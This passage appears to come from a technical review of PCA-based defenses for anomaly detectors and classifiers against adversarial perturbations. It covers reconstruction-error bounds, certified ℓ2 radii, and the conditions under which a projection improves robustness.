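Their method applies PCA to the internal code instead of the input. The code is a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. One PCA reduces the channels at each position to a single number, and another reduces the resulting map of positions to a few components. The method then reverses both steps and passes the result to the part of the network that rebuilds the image. For example, a code with 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid has 4,096 numbers. The first PCA reduces these to 64, and the second might reduce those to 8.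 The method updates the components along with the network's weights during training, then fixes them so an attacker cannot change them.

Heavy reduction limits an attacker who wants an anomaly to pass as normal. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of images that the network can produce. If the attacker changes an anomalous input $x$ by $\delta$, the rebuilding error is at least

$$\operatorname{dist}(x,\mathcal M) - \|\delta\|_2,$$

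where $\operatorname{dist}$ is the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the nearest image in the set. A network that can produce only 8s will therefore rebuild a 3 badly, whatever the attacker does to its internal code. An attacker can still try to make a normal 8 look anomalous by getting the network to rebuild a different 8. Reducing the code limits how different it can be, until the code becomes too small to represent normal variation.

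Lo and colleagues attacked the whole detector with projected gradient descent, raising the error on normal inputs and lowering it on anomalous ones. Earlier evaluations had changed only one of these two kinds of input. They report that their method improved robustness across eight attacks, five datasets and seven detectors, and also improved performance on clean data. The method also uses adversarial training, so the gains cannot be attributed to PCA alone.

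A simpler detector uses PCA alone and has an exact certificate. Its score is the length of the part of the input that PCA discards,

$$d(x) = \|(I-P)(x-\bar x)\|_2,$$

and it flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A change of length $\varepsilon$ moves the score by at most $\varepsilon$, and a change in the discarded subspace can achieve this, so the certified ℓ2 radius is $|d(x)-\tau|$. The attacker here works in the directions that a projection in front of a classifier would have removed. Keeping fewer components raises the scores of normal and anomalous inputs alike. It makes the detector more robust only if it moves the two groups farther from the threshold on their respective sides.

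### When a projection is likely to help

A projection is safer if the attacker cannot influence which directions it keeps. PCA fitted once to trusted training data meets this condition, but the low-rank approximation of a graph does not, because the defender recomputes it from the graph under attack. The same problem would arise if a spam filter refitted its PCA to incoming mail every night.

The projection must also remove directions that a realistic attacker would use. For sensor readings, one can test this by listing plausible forms of tampering, such as a miscalibrated sensor or a slight delay, and measuring how far each moves the class scores with and without the projection. For text, the list would contain word replacements. If these edits lie mostly in the kept subspace, a gain against ℓ2 attacks has little practical value.

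How many dimensions one can remove depends on the task. A novelty detector may need only a handful, while the activity classifier lost over two points of accuracy with 70 dimensions kept. Even when the classifier stays accurate, the projection helps only if the classifier was vulnerable in the discarded directions, which convolutional networks for MNIST apparently were not.
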